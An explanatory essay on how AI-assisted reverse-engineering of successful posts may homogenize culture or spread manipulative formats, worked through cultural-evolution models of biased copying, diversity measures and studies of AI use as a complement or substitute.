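# AI-assisted optimization of persuasive content and the narrowing of public culture

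## What is being asked, and the terms it is asked in

AI-assisted optimization of persuasive content is the use of AI models to work out why some posts, advertisements, headlines or arguments succeed, and then to produce more like them. Marketers and editors have long done this by hand, but a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, does it in minutes for anyone who asks. Once the practice is widespread, it could change public culture by making what people publish more alike, making formats that deceive or manipulate more common, or both.

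Reverse-engineering content means inferring from past results which features make content succeed, then producing new content with those features. For example, a LinkedIn writer might paste fifty successful posts into a chatbot and ask what they have in common. The chatbot might reply that most of them open with a one-line confession of failure, continue with a numbered list of lessons, and end by asking readers to comment. The writer then publishes new posts that follow this pattern. Marketing newsletters teach this method. In *How to use AI to reverse engineer successful LinkedIn posts*, Lehmann tells readers that the best creators copy what is already going viral.

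Now suppose a million writers do the same. No one has counted how many do, but the number is plausible. *The creator economy's stance on AI is shifting — again* (Mercante, 2026) reports a November 2025 poll by the marketing agency Billion Dollar Boy in which 87% of online creators had increased their use of AI in making content over the previous year. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generates more than 40% of long-form LinkedIn posts. In the study's own sample of nearly a million posts, the AI-assisted ones more often included requests to comment, share or follow.

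Researchers have also automated a more careful version of the writer's procedure. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pairs two AI agents. One proposes a hypothesis about why some items succeed. The other turns it into a measurable feature, runs a statistical test and reports the result, and the first then revises the hypothesis. On a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, the system found that replies among the first to be posted succeeded in 19.9% of cases, compared with 9.5% for later replies. The team then tested one of the system's hypotheses on a large consumer brand's live web traffic. A sign-up form centred on the page with a soft shadow behind it drew 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 for the existing design. Neither feature concerns the quality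 of the argument or the product.

The LinkedIn writer's shortcut is weaker because she looks only at successful posts. Forty of her fifty examples may open with a confession, but she can't tell whether confessions help without knowing how many failed posts open the same way. Patterns can mislead even in a full set of data. Sengupta and colleagues showed that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" marks speakers from the majority party in the US Congress. It seemed to mark Republicans in one collection of speeches because 95% of them came from sessions with a Republican majority. A chatbot's unaided opinion is also unreliable, at least for a small model. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) found that a small model picked the more-clicked of two headlines 53.7% of the time when simply asked, and 86.5% after training on click records. Shared advice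 can make a million writers' posts alike even if the pattern behind it is wrong.

### Two outcomes, four combinations

Homogenization means that content made by different people or systems becomes more alike. If every chatbot recommends confessions and lists, readers will see those where they used to see jokes, reports and arguments, even if every confession is true. A manipulative format is a reusable form that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, such as a fabricated statistic in the opening line or a countdown clock on an offer that never ends.

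Culture becomes both more uniform and more manipulative if everyone adopts a winning pattern that opens with an invented figure. If everyone instead settles on the same plain explainer with its sources attached, culture becomes more uniform but no more manipulative. It can also become more varied and more manipulative. For example, a seller of food supplements who used to run one advertisement might now have a model write ten thousand, each with a different invented patient whose age, town and illness match the reader's.

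The board game Go is a real case of AI increasing variety without increasing manipulation. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that human players found bizarre. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reports that the quality of professional play had barely improved since 1950 and then rose abruptly. Players copied some of the program's moves, but they also began to make moves unlike either earlier human play or AlphaGo's own. The case is little guide to advertising, because a Go player has no audience to win over, but it does show that learning from AI need not narrow what people do.

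Uniformity can be good, as when a million posts all state the correct dose of a drug. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of variation depends on the task. A model asked about severe chronic pain should give everyone the same facts about dangerous doses, but it should still describe a range of treatments.

"Success" can mean engagement or persuasion. Engagement is measurable audience response, such as clicks, reactions, comments or shares. Persuasion is a change in what someone believes, wants or does. Readers may dislike clickbait and click it anyway, as Jung and An point out, and we can't tell from a click whether they believed the content. An open request for comments can raise engagement without deceiving anybody, so a rise in such requests is weak evidence that manipulation has spread.

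### Variation, transmission and selection

Cultural evolution is the study of how ideas, practices and styles vary, pass from person to person, and become more or less common in a population. Researchers count cultural variants, which are alternatives that people can copy, such as a headline style, a story or an argument. Variation is the existence of different variants, and it grows when people experiment, make mistakes or combine old things. Transmission is the passing on of a variant through observation or teaching, usually with some loss. Selection happens when people adopt some variants more than others because they are useful or popular, or because they fit what people already do. Variants can also become more or less common by chance, which is called drift. Scholars still disagree about how closely cultural variants resemble genes, but researchers can count variants without settling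 that question.

Earlier technologies also affected this process; the printing press, for example, changed transmission. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that AI affects all three parts at once. It adds variation when an image model combines concepts that people had kept apart, such as an armchair and an avocado, or when a program like AlphaGo finds solutions by playing against itself. It takes part in transmission when a chatbot explains, summarizes or rewrites something a person would otherwise have learned from another person, and it can pass on the slant of its training data. It affects selection through recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a feed and so decide which variants people see. People also select among AI outputs by rating them, and among AI products by using one and dropping another. The article offers a framework for where to look for AI's effects on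 culture, and it labels its list of likely effects as tentative conjectures.

Reverse-engineering links two of these processes, selection and variation. The fifty posts have survived selection, and the writer bases new posts on them, so the new posts start out close to the old winners. Creators have always guessed at what will do well in a feed, but AI makes this faster, and a great many writers now ask the same few models. Brinkmann and colleagues describe two opposite ways the wider process could go. If models train repeatedly on text that models wrote, their output can shrink to a handful of common variants, which researchers call model collapse. If models instead adapt to each user's views, people may end up with so little in common that they cannot talk to each other, which they call a "Tower of Babel" scenario.

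People's habits of learning partly determine which variants they copy. A content bias is a tendency to notice, remember or pass on a variant because of what it says. For example, in experiments where people retell a story along a chain, information about threats or disgusting things tends to survive. A prestige bias is a tendency to copy people whom others respect or attend to, whatever they say. Modellers write each bias as a rule for how likely a person is to adopt a given variant.

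"Bias" here means a tendency in learning, not an error or a prejudice. Attending to threats makes sense wherever a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm, and copying a respected hunter is an easy way to learn to hunt without knowing which of his habits matter. Not knowing what matters can also mislead the LinkedIn writer. If her fifty posts come from famous accounts, readers may have been responding to the name, but the chatbot will attribute the posts' success to the confession and the list.

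### How a language model is trained

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that this objective favours the typical over the idiosyncratic, and that people who read the output carry its phrasing into their own writing.

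Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In the standard order, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model is first trained on examples of instructions and good responses. Next, people compare the model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. It does not need to be able to write. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) adds that some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons.

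In terms of cultural evolution, this is selection by raters. A developer can also replace the raters with records of clicks or votes, and the model then learns to produce whatever drew clicks or votes, honest or not. The LinkedIn writer, by contrast, puts her fifty posts into the prompt, the text she gives the chatbot to work from, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

### Measuring diversity

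Suppose someone sorts 100 posts into four formats: confession, list, joke and news report. Counting formats gives four whether each has 25 posts or one of them has 97. A better measure takes account of the shares. Write p for the share of each format; the Shannon entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄),

where ln is the natural logarithm. H measures how uncertain one would be about the format of a post drawn at random. Raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power H turns that uncertainty back into a number of formats, exp(H), the effective number of variants.

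| Posts in each format | H | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.39 | 4.00 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.94 | 2.56 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.17 | 1.18 |

In the middle row, the dominant format contributes 0.7 × 0.357, or 0.25, and the other three contribute 0.1 × 2.303 each, or 0.69 together. The sum is 0.94, and exp(0.94) is 2.56. The mix is as varied as about two and a half equally common formats, which is how *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains the number. Ratios between scores can also be read literally, so *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which sorts the claims in AI output into classes by meaning and applies the same formula, can call a model with double the score effectively twice as diverse. The formula does not measure honesty, so four kinds of fake testimonial in the same proportions would produce the same figures in the table.

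The measure treats all categories as completely different from one another, a weakness that *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out. "Five lessons from my divorce" and "seven lessons from my divorce" count as two variants if someone puts them in separate categories. Embedding similarity avoids the need for categories. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding, which acts like a position on a map where texts with related meanings are close together. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) traces the idea to older work in cognitive science that placed concepts in a geometric space. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. Averaging the score over all pairs describes a whole collection,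 and a higher average means less diversity. How high a score must be before two texts count as "the same" is disputed.

Both measures leave the kind of sameness unspecified. Two posts can share their wording, their meaning or their format, and they can share one without the others. "I got fired. Best day of my life." and "Losing my job turned out to be a blessing" mean much the same in different words. A confession and list about dairy farming and another about tax law share a format and almost nothing else. Embeddings respond strongly to topic, so they may well place those two posts far apart. Dhingra cites work on AI-written stories whose words differed while their plots repeated. A study that finds stable diversity in wording, meaning or format has not ruled out a fall in the other two.

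Measured variety also depends on whose work is counted together. Suppose four writers publish equally often, and each uses a single format that none of the others use. The effective number of formats is 1 within each writer's work and 4 across the whole collection. Then all four consult the same chatbot, and each begins to alternate evenly between confessions and lists. The effective number rises to 2 within each writer's work but falls to 2 across the collection. All four could truthfully say that AI had widened their range, even though the variety available to their readers had halved.

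## How biased copying changes what a culture contains

When the four writers consulted the same chatbot, they all changed format at once. In a larger population, formats spread and decline more slowly, as people see what others publish and copy some of it. *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (Boyd and Richerson, 1985) presents mathematical models of this kind of change. Besides content and prestige biases, people may favour a variant because it is common or because it is rare, and these biases affect variety differently.

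### Copying a format for its content

Let confession posts make up a share p of all posts, and divide time into rounds. In each round every writer looks at the previous round's posts and picks one to imitate. If writers pick at random, the share of confessions stays at p, apart from chance. Now suppose that a writer is 1 + s times as likely to pick any given confession as any other given post. The number s is the copying advantage, and the share in the next round is

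p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps).

The numerator is the combined weight of the confessions. The denominator is the weight of all posts, p(1 + s) + (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 + ps. The other formats keep a share of (1 − p) / (1 + ps), and dividing the first share by the second gives the odds of a confession:

p′ / (1 − p′) = (1 + s) × p / (1 − p).

So the odds grow by a factor of 1 + s each round. A format that makes up 10% of posts has odds of 1 to 9, and its odds must grow ninefold for it to reach half of all posts. That takes ln 9 / ln(1 + s) rounds, or about 45 when s = 0.05 and about 23 when s = 0.10. Growing from half to 90% takes the same number of rounds.

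The share follows an S-shaped curve over time. *Model 3*, a chapter of Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, explains the shape. At first there are few examples to copy, and at the end there are few people left to convert, so the share rises fastest in the middle. The spread of postage stamps across 37 countries followed such a curve.

The loss of variety can be large even when s is small. Suppose ten formats start with 10% each, so the effective number of variants is 10. When the favoured format reaches 50% and the other nine divide the rest equally, the effective number falls to 6. When it reaches 90%, the effective number falls to 1.7.

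AI-assisted reverse-engineering could speed this up. If a chatbot finds a better opening line for confessions, it raises s, and doubling a small s roughly halves the number of rounds. AI could also shorten the rounds themselves. Forty-five rounds take most of a year if writers change their habits weekly, but only a month and a half if they change them daily. Finally, AI could remove a limit on how common confessions become, by drafting them for anyone. If only a fifth of writers can produce a convincing confession unaided, and all writers publish equally often, confessions cannot exceed 20% of posts without such help, however much readers like them.

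All this depends on relative advantage. If the chatbot makes jokes, lists and news reports more appealing by the same factor as confessions, s does not change and no format gains on the others.

The practice of reverse-engineering can also spread by copying. *Cultural traits operating in senders are driving forces of cultural evolution* (Enquist, Jansson and colleagues, 2024) models traits that make people more persuasive, such as skill in rhetoric. In the simplest version, people with the trait convert others at rate a, people without it win them back at rate b, and newcomers who lack the trait replace existing members at rate d. The trait survives if a − b is greater than d, settling at a share of 1 − d/(a − b) of the population. With d = 0.02, that share is 60% if a − b is 0.05 and 80% if a − b is 0.10. When a person can have only one of two such traits, only the more effective trait survives.

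Habits that affect how people receive information evolve in the opposite direction. Enquist and colleagues found that such a habit survives on its own only if it makes people harder to influence, because they are then also harder to talk out of the habit. For example, a reader who has learned to scroll past confessions never sees the post that might get her reading them again. Writers who improve their techniques could therefore meet growing resistance from readers. However, the model assumes that everyone meets everyone else at random, which isn't true of a social media feed.

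### Copying people

In *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Henrich and McElreath (2003) use the story of the explorers Burke and Wills to illustrate how much people depend on learning from others. The two ran out of food in the Australian desert on an expedition that began in 1860. They had seen Aboriginal people make bread from nardoo, a fern, and came to live on it, but they did not know the local method for removing its toxins, and both died. A third member of the party, King, survived because the Yantruwanta people took him in.

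A learner who cannot tell which steps matter does better to copy everything a successful person does. Henrich and Gil-White (2001) built a theory of prestige on this idea in *The evolution of prestige*. They argue that natural selection favoured learners who could rank the people around them and copy the most successful. In their account, it also favoured learners who flattered and deferred to those people, because this let the learners spend more time with them and copy more of what they knew. They define prestige as the deference people freely give in exchange for access to knowledge. On LinkedIn, a follower count makes some of that deference visible to strangers, although following someone takes little effort and brings no private lessons.

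The effect on variety depends on how unevenly people choose whom to copy. Call the people they copy "models", which here means role models and not AI models. Let each learner copy person i with probability wᵢ, where the probabilities add up to 1. Two learners both copy person i with probability wᵢ², so the chance that they copied the same person is the sum of these squares, Σwᵢ². The effective number of models is

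1 / Σwᵢ²,

the number of equally popular models that would give the same chance.

With 1,000 equally popular models, each wᵢ is 0.001, the squares add up to 0.001, and the effective number is 1,000. If one model draws half of all copying and the other 999 models share the rest equally, the popular model contributes 0.5², or 0.25, to the sum. The others together add 0.00025, so the effective number is about 4.

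Two learners who copy the same person end up with the same format. Suppose everyone, including the most-copied person, copies someone afresh each round and nobody invents anything. The chance that two learners have different formats then falls each round by a fraction Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is the probability of copying person i. If 1,000 people are equally likely to be copied, that chance falls by 0.1% a round and takes almost 700 rounds to halve. If one star is copied about half the time, it falls by about 25% a round, and only 6% of it remains after ten rounds. No format had an advantage in this example, so prestige alone narrowed the culture, and the format that won was whichever one the most-copied people happened to use.

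The size of a population is therefore a poor predictor of its cultural variety. In *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022) compare a steady population of 500 with a population of 1,000 that had shrunk to 10 people ten generations earlier. If one act of learning in ten produces something new, they expect 223 variants in the steady population and 41 in the one that shrank. They show that if only a fixed number of people can serve as role models in each generation, the effective size equals that number, however many people are learning. A million writers who all learned from the same 50 accounts would lose variety by chance about as fast as a population of 50.

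A chatbot can take the star's place. If half of all writers take their format from one chatbot that gives them all the same answer, the effective number of role models is again at most about 4. If the chatbot gives different writers different answers, it acts more like a group of role models, and the effective number is higher.

Copying successful people also spreads traits that don't contribute to their success. *Model 4*, the next chapter of the tutorial, simulates people who have two traits, one that raises their payoff and one that has no effect. The useful trait starts at 1% of the population, and nearly everyone who has it also has a particular version of the useless one. Learners copy both traits from successful people, so that version rises along with the useful trait to about 95%. Without that initial link, the useless trait only drifts. Modellers call this hitch-hiking, and the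 chapter's everyday example is a footballer's tattoos. Confessions in posts by famous LinkedIn accounts may spread in the same way, as may invented statistics.

Boyd and Richerson also considered people who copy a role model's tastes along with his behaviour. A fan may copy both the footballer's tattoo and his liking for tattoos, and then look for role models with more tattoos. Under some conditions the trait and the taste push each other to extremes, much as peahens' preferences may have driven the growth of the peacock's tail. *Model 4* mentions yam growing in Micronesia as a possible case. If writers and readers learn their tastes from the same accounts, confessions could become more lurid each year even if nobody wanted that at first.

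### Reconstructing instead of copying

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others object that people rarely copy ideas in the way these models assume. A listener hears part of a story, infers what the speaker meant, and rebuilds the story from her own knowledge and expectations. Different people change stories in similar ways, so stories drift towards forms that are easy to understand and rebuild. These forms are called attractors, which give cultural attraction theory its name. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, contrasts the view that culture changes because people choose some variants over others with the view that it changes because they alter what they receive.

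Modellers can represent this alteration as biased mutation, the subject of *Model 2*. Let a fraction m of the people who receive any other format turn it into a confession. The new share of confessions is

p′ = p + m(1 − p).

With m = 0.05, a format that starts at 10% gains 4.5 percentage points in the first round, compared with 0.45 points under a copying advantage of 0.05. It passes 50% in the twelfth round instead of the forty-fifth. The format spreads fastest at the start, when most posts can still be altered. Alteration can also create a format that nobody used before, which a copying advantage cannot do.

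A chatbot that edits drafts could produce this effect. If it turns one in twenty jokes or reports into a confession, confessions spread even if no writer chooses to imitate one.

Sperber and others who shared his view concluded that models of selective copying could not explain stable traditions. Henrich and Boyd (2002) accepted much of the objection and built it into the models they offered in reply. In one model, ideas vary continuously, and several strong attractors pull every reconstruction towards one standard form or another. The standard forms then behave like separate variants, and even a weak preference in copying determines which becomes common. In another, individuals copy very inaccurately, but the population still preserves its traditions.

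The reply makes the two views compatible, since attractors can determine which formats exist while selection determines how common each one is. A chatbot might push every draft towards a confession, a list or a joke, and readers' responses would then determine which of the three becomes most common.

### Audiences that tire of what is common

So far s has been constant, which means that readers like the thousandth confession as much as the first. If they tire of common formats, the advantage shrinks as the share grows. The simplest version is a straight line,

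s(p) = s₀ − cp,

where s₀ is the advantage of the format when it is rare and c is the rate at which familiarity reduces it. With s₀ = 0.10 and c = 0.25, the advantage disappears when p = 0.10/0.25, or 40%. At a share of 10% the advantage is 0.075, and the share rises to 10.7% in the next round. At 70% it is −0.075, and the share falls to 68.3%. The format settles at 40% from either side. If nine other formats divide the remaining 60% equally, the effective number of variants is about 7.3, far more than the 1.7 that remained when one format held 90%.

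Reverse-engineering could shift this balance. If it doubles s₀ to 0.20, the format settles at 80%, and if it raises s₀ above 0.25, the format takes over completely. But readers may tire faster when they can tell that a chatbot wrote the post. If that doubles c to 0.50 while s₀ stays at 0.10, the format settles at 20%.

Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, measured such a curve in the names of 245 million Americans. Names given to about one baby in 10,000 grew by 1.4% a year on average, while names given to more than one in 100 declined by 1.6% a year. In the United States, France, the Netherlands and Norway, the growth rate crossed zero at between 8 and 32 births per 10,000, so parents turn against a name long before it reaches 1% of births. A name is useful largely because it distinguishes one child from another. A post format does not have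 to do that, so readers may tolerate a much larger share, and its crossing point has to be measured separately.

Some names also did better than others at every level of popularity. Biblical names made up nearly 40% of the most popular group and only 2% of the rarest. The straight line for these names has a higher s₀. Boredom therefore holds back a common variant without removing its other advantages.

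People can also prefer what is common. *Model 5* defines conformity as a disproportionate tendency to adopt the majority's variant. In Deffner and colleagues' formula, each variant's chance of adoption depends on its share raised to a power. If 70% of writers use confessions and 30% use lists, a power of 1.5 gives confessions a 78% chance of adoption, and a power of 0.5 gives them 60%. In their simulations, conformity reduced variety and its opposite increased it. A writer who asks a chatbot what most successful posts have in common is in effect asking for help conforming.

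The straight-line model settles at a fixed share, but real fashions rise and fall. Newberry and Plotkin point out that popularity alone cannot explain this, because a rising dog breed and a falling one can have the same share of registrations. They simulated owners who prefer newer breeds, with each new breed slightly more attractive than the one before. The simulation produced cycles like those in 80 years of American Kennel Club records, in which a breed's appeal fell by about 1% a year relative to newer ones.

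In *The Logic of Fashion Cycles*, Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2012) offer another explanation, in which people copy preferences as well as traits. A trait spreads while many people want it. Once most people have it, those who have it but don't much care for it become the most influential, because they seldom change in response to others. People who copy them pick up their indifference, and the trait declines. In the single-trait version of the model, a fashion begins only if enough people already like the trait, however common it is when introduced. If that holds for posts, flooding a feed with machine-written confessions would not be enough to make them fashionable.

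The model also explains why baby names and dog breeds that become popular quickly tend to lose popularity quickly. Random copying does not produce this pattern. A model in which high-status people drop whatever others have copied does, but it cannot explain lasting styles such as the four-in-hand tie knot.

Other work also concludes that fashion needs a force besides imitation. *Understanding Fashion Cycles as a Social Choice* (2010) combines social influence with boredom and notes that influence alone does not create cycles. *Fashion and art cycles are driven by counter-dominance signals of elite competition* (2019) reports that random copying fails to reproduce the cycles in music styles, while three rival theories all succeed. To distinguish between these three, the study compared the instruments used in different styles. Two of the theories predict that each popular style tends to use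 the opposite instruments from the last, and the third predicts no connection.

Cycles in popularity complicate any claim about uniformity. If confessions make up 90% of posts this spring and jokes make up 90% next spring, readers see little variety at either time, but a collection that pools both years looks varied. A study has to measure variety within short periods as well as across long ones.

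### Separate niches and new variation

A format can become dominant everywhere or only in its own niche. Professions with separate readers can each settle on a different format, as the four writers did before they consulted the chatbot. They lose that variety if they all take the same advice.

Who learns from whom affects how much variety a culture keeps, even when no format has an advantage. In simulations by Deffner and colleagues, networks in which people learned mostly from close neighbours kept more variety than networks with a few highly connected people, because a rare variant could survive within a local cluster. A little movement between two separate populations increased the variety within each, but further movement added little. An AI tool that occasionally shows dairy farmers a format from tax law might therefore widen the range of what they write, while one that gives both fields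 the same advice could erase the difference between them.

Variety also depends on how often people try something new. *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* gives the balance between invention and chance loss as

θ = 2Nₑμ,

where Nₑ is the effective number of models, μ is the probability that an act of copying produces a new variant, and θ is a measure of lasting diversity. When the two forces balance, the chance that two people share a variant is roughly 1/(1 + θ). If one copy in 100 is new, that chance is about 5% with 1,000 effective models and about 93% with 4. The culture with 4 effective models would need 250 times the rate of invention to keep the same θ, which is impossible here because it would require more than one invention per copy.

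Girls' names show the effect of μ. In the American data, Newberry and Plotkin found that existing girls' names grew 0.66% a year more slowly than boys' names at almost every level of popularity. They infer that parents introduce new names for girls more often, which dilutes the shares of the old ones. The data included 1.63 girls' names for every boys' name. AI could raise or lower μ, depending on whether writers use it to try unfamiliar combinations or to repeat what worked last month.

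Copying also becomes less useful as more people do it. Henrich and McElreath describe a proof by Rogers about copying in a changing environment. If everyone copies, nobody notices the change, and the first person to investigate for herself does better than the others. Similarly, if all other LinkedIn writers study last year's posts, a writer who finds out what readers want today has an advantage. This gives some people a reason to experiment even when most do not, although everyone using the same chatbot may quickly copy their discoveries.

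### What researchers would have to measure

A rising curve alone cannot show which of these explanations is correct. *Model 4* shows that favouring successful people and favouring a useful trait produce almost identical S-curves when the trait alone determines success. *Model 3* shows that alteration by individuals can sometimes produce an S-curve too, though the simplest form of alteration does not.

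Even complete records may not show why a variant spread. In *Human Communication Systems Evolve by Cultural Selection*, Fay, Tamariz and colleagues (2014) analysed groups of eight people who communicated ideas by drawing, without words. For "soap opera", one group began with several signs, including a television, a shower, and a bar of soap with a musical note. By the fourth round, everyone used some version of the soap and the note. The team fitted models to 64 such histories. Random copying adequately explained 28% of them. In another 19%, some bias was at work, but the data could not show which. Content bias, with or without a bias towards one's own or other people's signs, had clear support in 37%.

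Chess has much longer records. In research presented to the Cultural Evolution Society (2024), a team estimated how a move's popularity, its past success and the prestige of earlier players each affected players' choices. Many moves lost appeal as they became common, and success and prestige also influenced choices. A similar study of posts would need to record which posts people saw before writing, including posts that failed, and what a chatbot recommended.

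A researcher could separate the effect of content from that of prestige by showing similar readers the same post under a famous name and an unknown one, and recording how many imitate it. She would have to compare a format's growth when it is rare with its growth when it is common to estimate s₀ and c. Newberry and Plotkin's method estimates that average growth whatever the cause, so it could show that common formats decline, but not whether boredom or a taste for novelty is responsible. She could detect alteration by comparing writers' drafts with the chatbot's edited versions. She would also need the length of a round, the rate at which new formats appear, and separate figures for each niche.

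None of these measurements can show whether a format is manipulative, because true and invented confessions with the same s spread at the same speed. Finding out requires checking which posts are true and estimating a separate advantage for the deceptive ones. Suppose true and invented confessions start out equally common, with advantages of 0.05 and 0.10. The ratio of invented to true confessions grows by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each round, so after 45 rounds there are about eight invented confessions for every true one. If the advantages are swapped, there are about eight true confessions for every invented one. Confessions as a whole take over equally fast in both cases, so the two cases can't be distinguished by counting formats alone.

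## Mathematical models of populations that rely on AI

Biased copying determines which formats become common. People also get better at using a format as they learn from one another, and AI may change how fast they improve. Models of cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on the skills of the last, describe this kind of improvement. In these models, copying errors can improve skills as well as degrade them.

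### Learning from the most skilled person

Henrich (2004) built the model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to explain a puzzle about Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had stopped making bone tools about 3,500 years ago, yet their stone tools had improved slightly.

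In the model, N people each have a skill level z, and every learner tries to copy the most skilled person, whose skill is z_j. Most learners fall short, typically by an amount α. Luck and experimentation make their results vary, and β measures the spread. Each result is a random draw from the Gumbel distribution Gumbel(z_j − α, β). This distribution is a lopsided bell curve that peaks at z_j − α, with a long right tail representing the few learners who surpass the person they copied.

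The best of N draws lies on average β(ln N + 0.577) above the peak, so the best skill in the population changes each round by

Δz = β(ln N + 0.577) − α.

Average skill eventually changes at the same rate. A larger population improves faster because it makes more attempts, and the best of many attempts is better than the best of a few.

With β = 1 and 4,000 learners, an easy craft (α = 5) improves by 3.87 a round and a hard one (α = 8) by 0.87. With 1,000 learners, the easy craft improves by 2.48 a round, but the hard one declines by 0.52. Henrich argues that isolation had this effect in Tasmania. Setting Δz to zero gives the population needed to maintain a skill, exp(α/β − 0.577), which is about 83 people for the easy craft and 1,670 for the hard one.

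### Two ways of using AI

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) added AI to this model in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. They distinguish people who use AI as a complement, asking for suggestions but producing the final work themselves, from people who use it as a substitute and let it do most of the work. They assume that both uses lower α and β, so users fall less far short of the role model but their results vary less. In their main comparison, complement use cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, and substitute use cuts both by 50%.

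The table applies these reductions to 1,000 people with α = 5 and β = 1. The average learner's result minus the role model's is 0.577β − α.

| Use of AI | α | β | Average result relative to role model | Change in best skill per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 1.00 | −4.42 | +2.48 |
| Complement | 4.00 | 0.95 | −3.45 | +3.11 |
| Substitute | 2.50 | 0.50 | −2.21 | +1.24 |

People who use AI as a substitute get the best average result immediately, but a population of them improves only half as fast as one without AI. Using AI as a complement speeds up improvement. It reduces the typical shortfall by 1.00, while the loss from the narrower spread is only 0.37.

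People in the model also copy one another's AI habits. Each person compares herself with someone chosen at random, and the more skilled that person is, the more likely she is to adopt his habit. To see which habit wins, Zhong and colleagues used the replicator equation,

ẋ_s = x_s(π_s − π̄),

where x_s is the share of people with habit s, ẋ_s is its rate of change, π_s is their average skill and π̄ is the average for everyone. A habit spreads if its users do better than average. Complement use displaced non-use, but substitute use displaced both and was the only habit that lasted.

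The table shows why. In a mixed population everyone copies the same role model, so substitute users are always 1.24 ahead of complement users on average. But a wide spread of results benefits everyone. Suppose 500 complement users and 500 substitute users copy the same person. The best complement user will be about 2.45 above that person, and the best substitute user about 0.90 above. In the next round all 1,000 can copy the best complement user, so substitute users also benefit from the complement users' experiments.

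If the three populations in the table are separate and start from the same best skill, complement users overtake substitute users in average skill in the second round, and non-users do so in the third. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, complement runs overtook substitute runs after 18 generations. Those runs started with only 10% of people using AI, so the timing also depended on how fast AI use spread. They also used α = 1 and β = 0.5, and with these values the formula gives almost the same rate of improvement with complement use (2.76) as without AI (2.74). The 18-generation result applies only to those settings and can't be converted into years.

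### Competition between groups

Complement use can survive if people mostly keep to their own group. Zhong and colleagues modeled 1,000 people in three groups: one that started without AI, one with 10% complement users and one with 10% substitute users. People learned skills only within their group but sometimes copied AI habits from outsiders. A group of complement users produced better role models over time, and its habit could then spread to the other groups.

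This worked only when the boundaries were strong. Across 100 runs at each setting, complement use spread through the whole population when more than about 90% of encounters were within groups. With weaker boundaries, substitute use spread into the complement group before that group built up its lead. The paper also shows a single run in which 85% was enough, but the settings printed for that run give both uses the same cut in α. That should leave substitute users with no advantage, so the repeated runs are better evidence.

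Even this success is limited. Let Dα and Dβ be the proportions by which AI cuts α and β. Zhong and colleagues show that AI slows improvement when

Dβ / Dα > α / [β(ln N + 0.577)].

The right-hand side of the paper's formula is below 1 for any skill that improves without AI. In the repeated runs, complement use cut α by 20% and β by 50%, a ratio of 2.5, so the formula implies that complement use of this kind also slows a growing culture. Competition between groups protected the less harmful use of AI, but people would have improved faster without either use.

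Boundaries also slow improvement, because they reduce the number of people each learner can copy. In the worked example, complement users improve by 3.11 a round as one population of 1,000 and by 2.07 in isolated groups of 333, which is still more than the 1.24 for a single population of substitute users. It is hard to imagine 90% of encounters staying within a profession or a town on a platform where strangers constantly see each other's posts.

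*Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024) describes a small simulation in which limiting contact between AI agents also slowed the loss of variety. Ten agents wrote new stories based on one another's for ten rounds. The stories became similar fastest when every agent saw all the others' work, and more slowly when each saw only its neighbours'. The team ran each arrangement five times and called the results preliminary.

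### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Zhong and colleagues chose the fall in spread themselves, and they acknowledge that the model lacks strong quantitative validation. Their choice strongly affects the result. In the worked example, substitute use halves both α and β, but if it halved α and cut β by less than a third, it would speed up improvement.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, instead use measured differences between texts. If a share x of people use AI, collective diversity is

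D(x) = (1 − x)²D_H + x²D_A + 2x(1 − x)D_HA.

Here D_H is the average difference between two texts written without AI, D_A is the average difference between two written with it, and D_HA is the average difference between one of each. If D_H and D_HA are both 0.60 and D_A is 0.40, diversity falls only to 0.55 when half the population uses AI, but to 0.40 when everyone does. If AI-assisted texts differ more from human ones, so that D_HA is instead 0.70, diversity rises to about 0.63 when a quarter of the population uses AI, then falls as more people adopt it. In the team's experiments, diversity generally declined as adoption rose, most steeply when people simply copied the AI's text.

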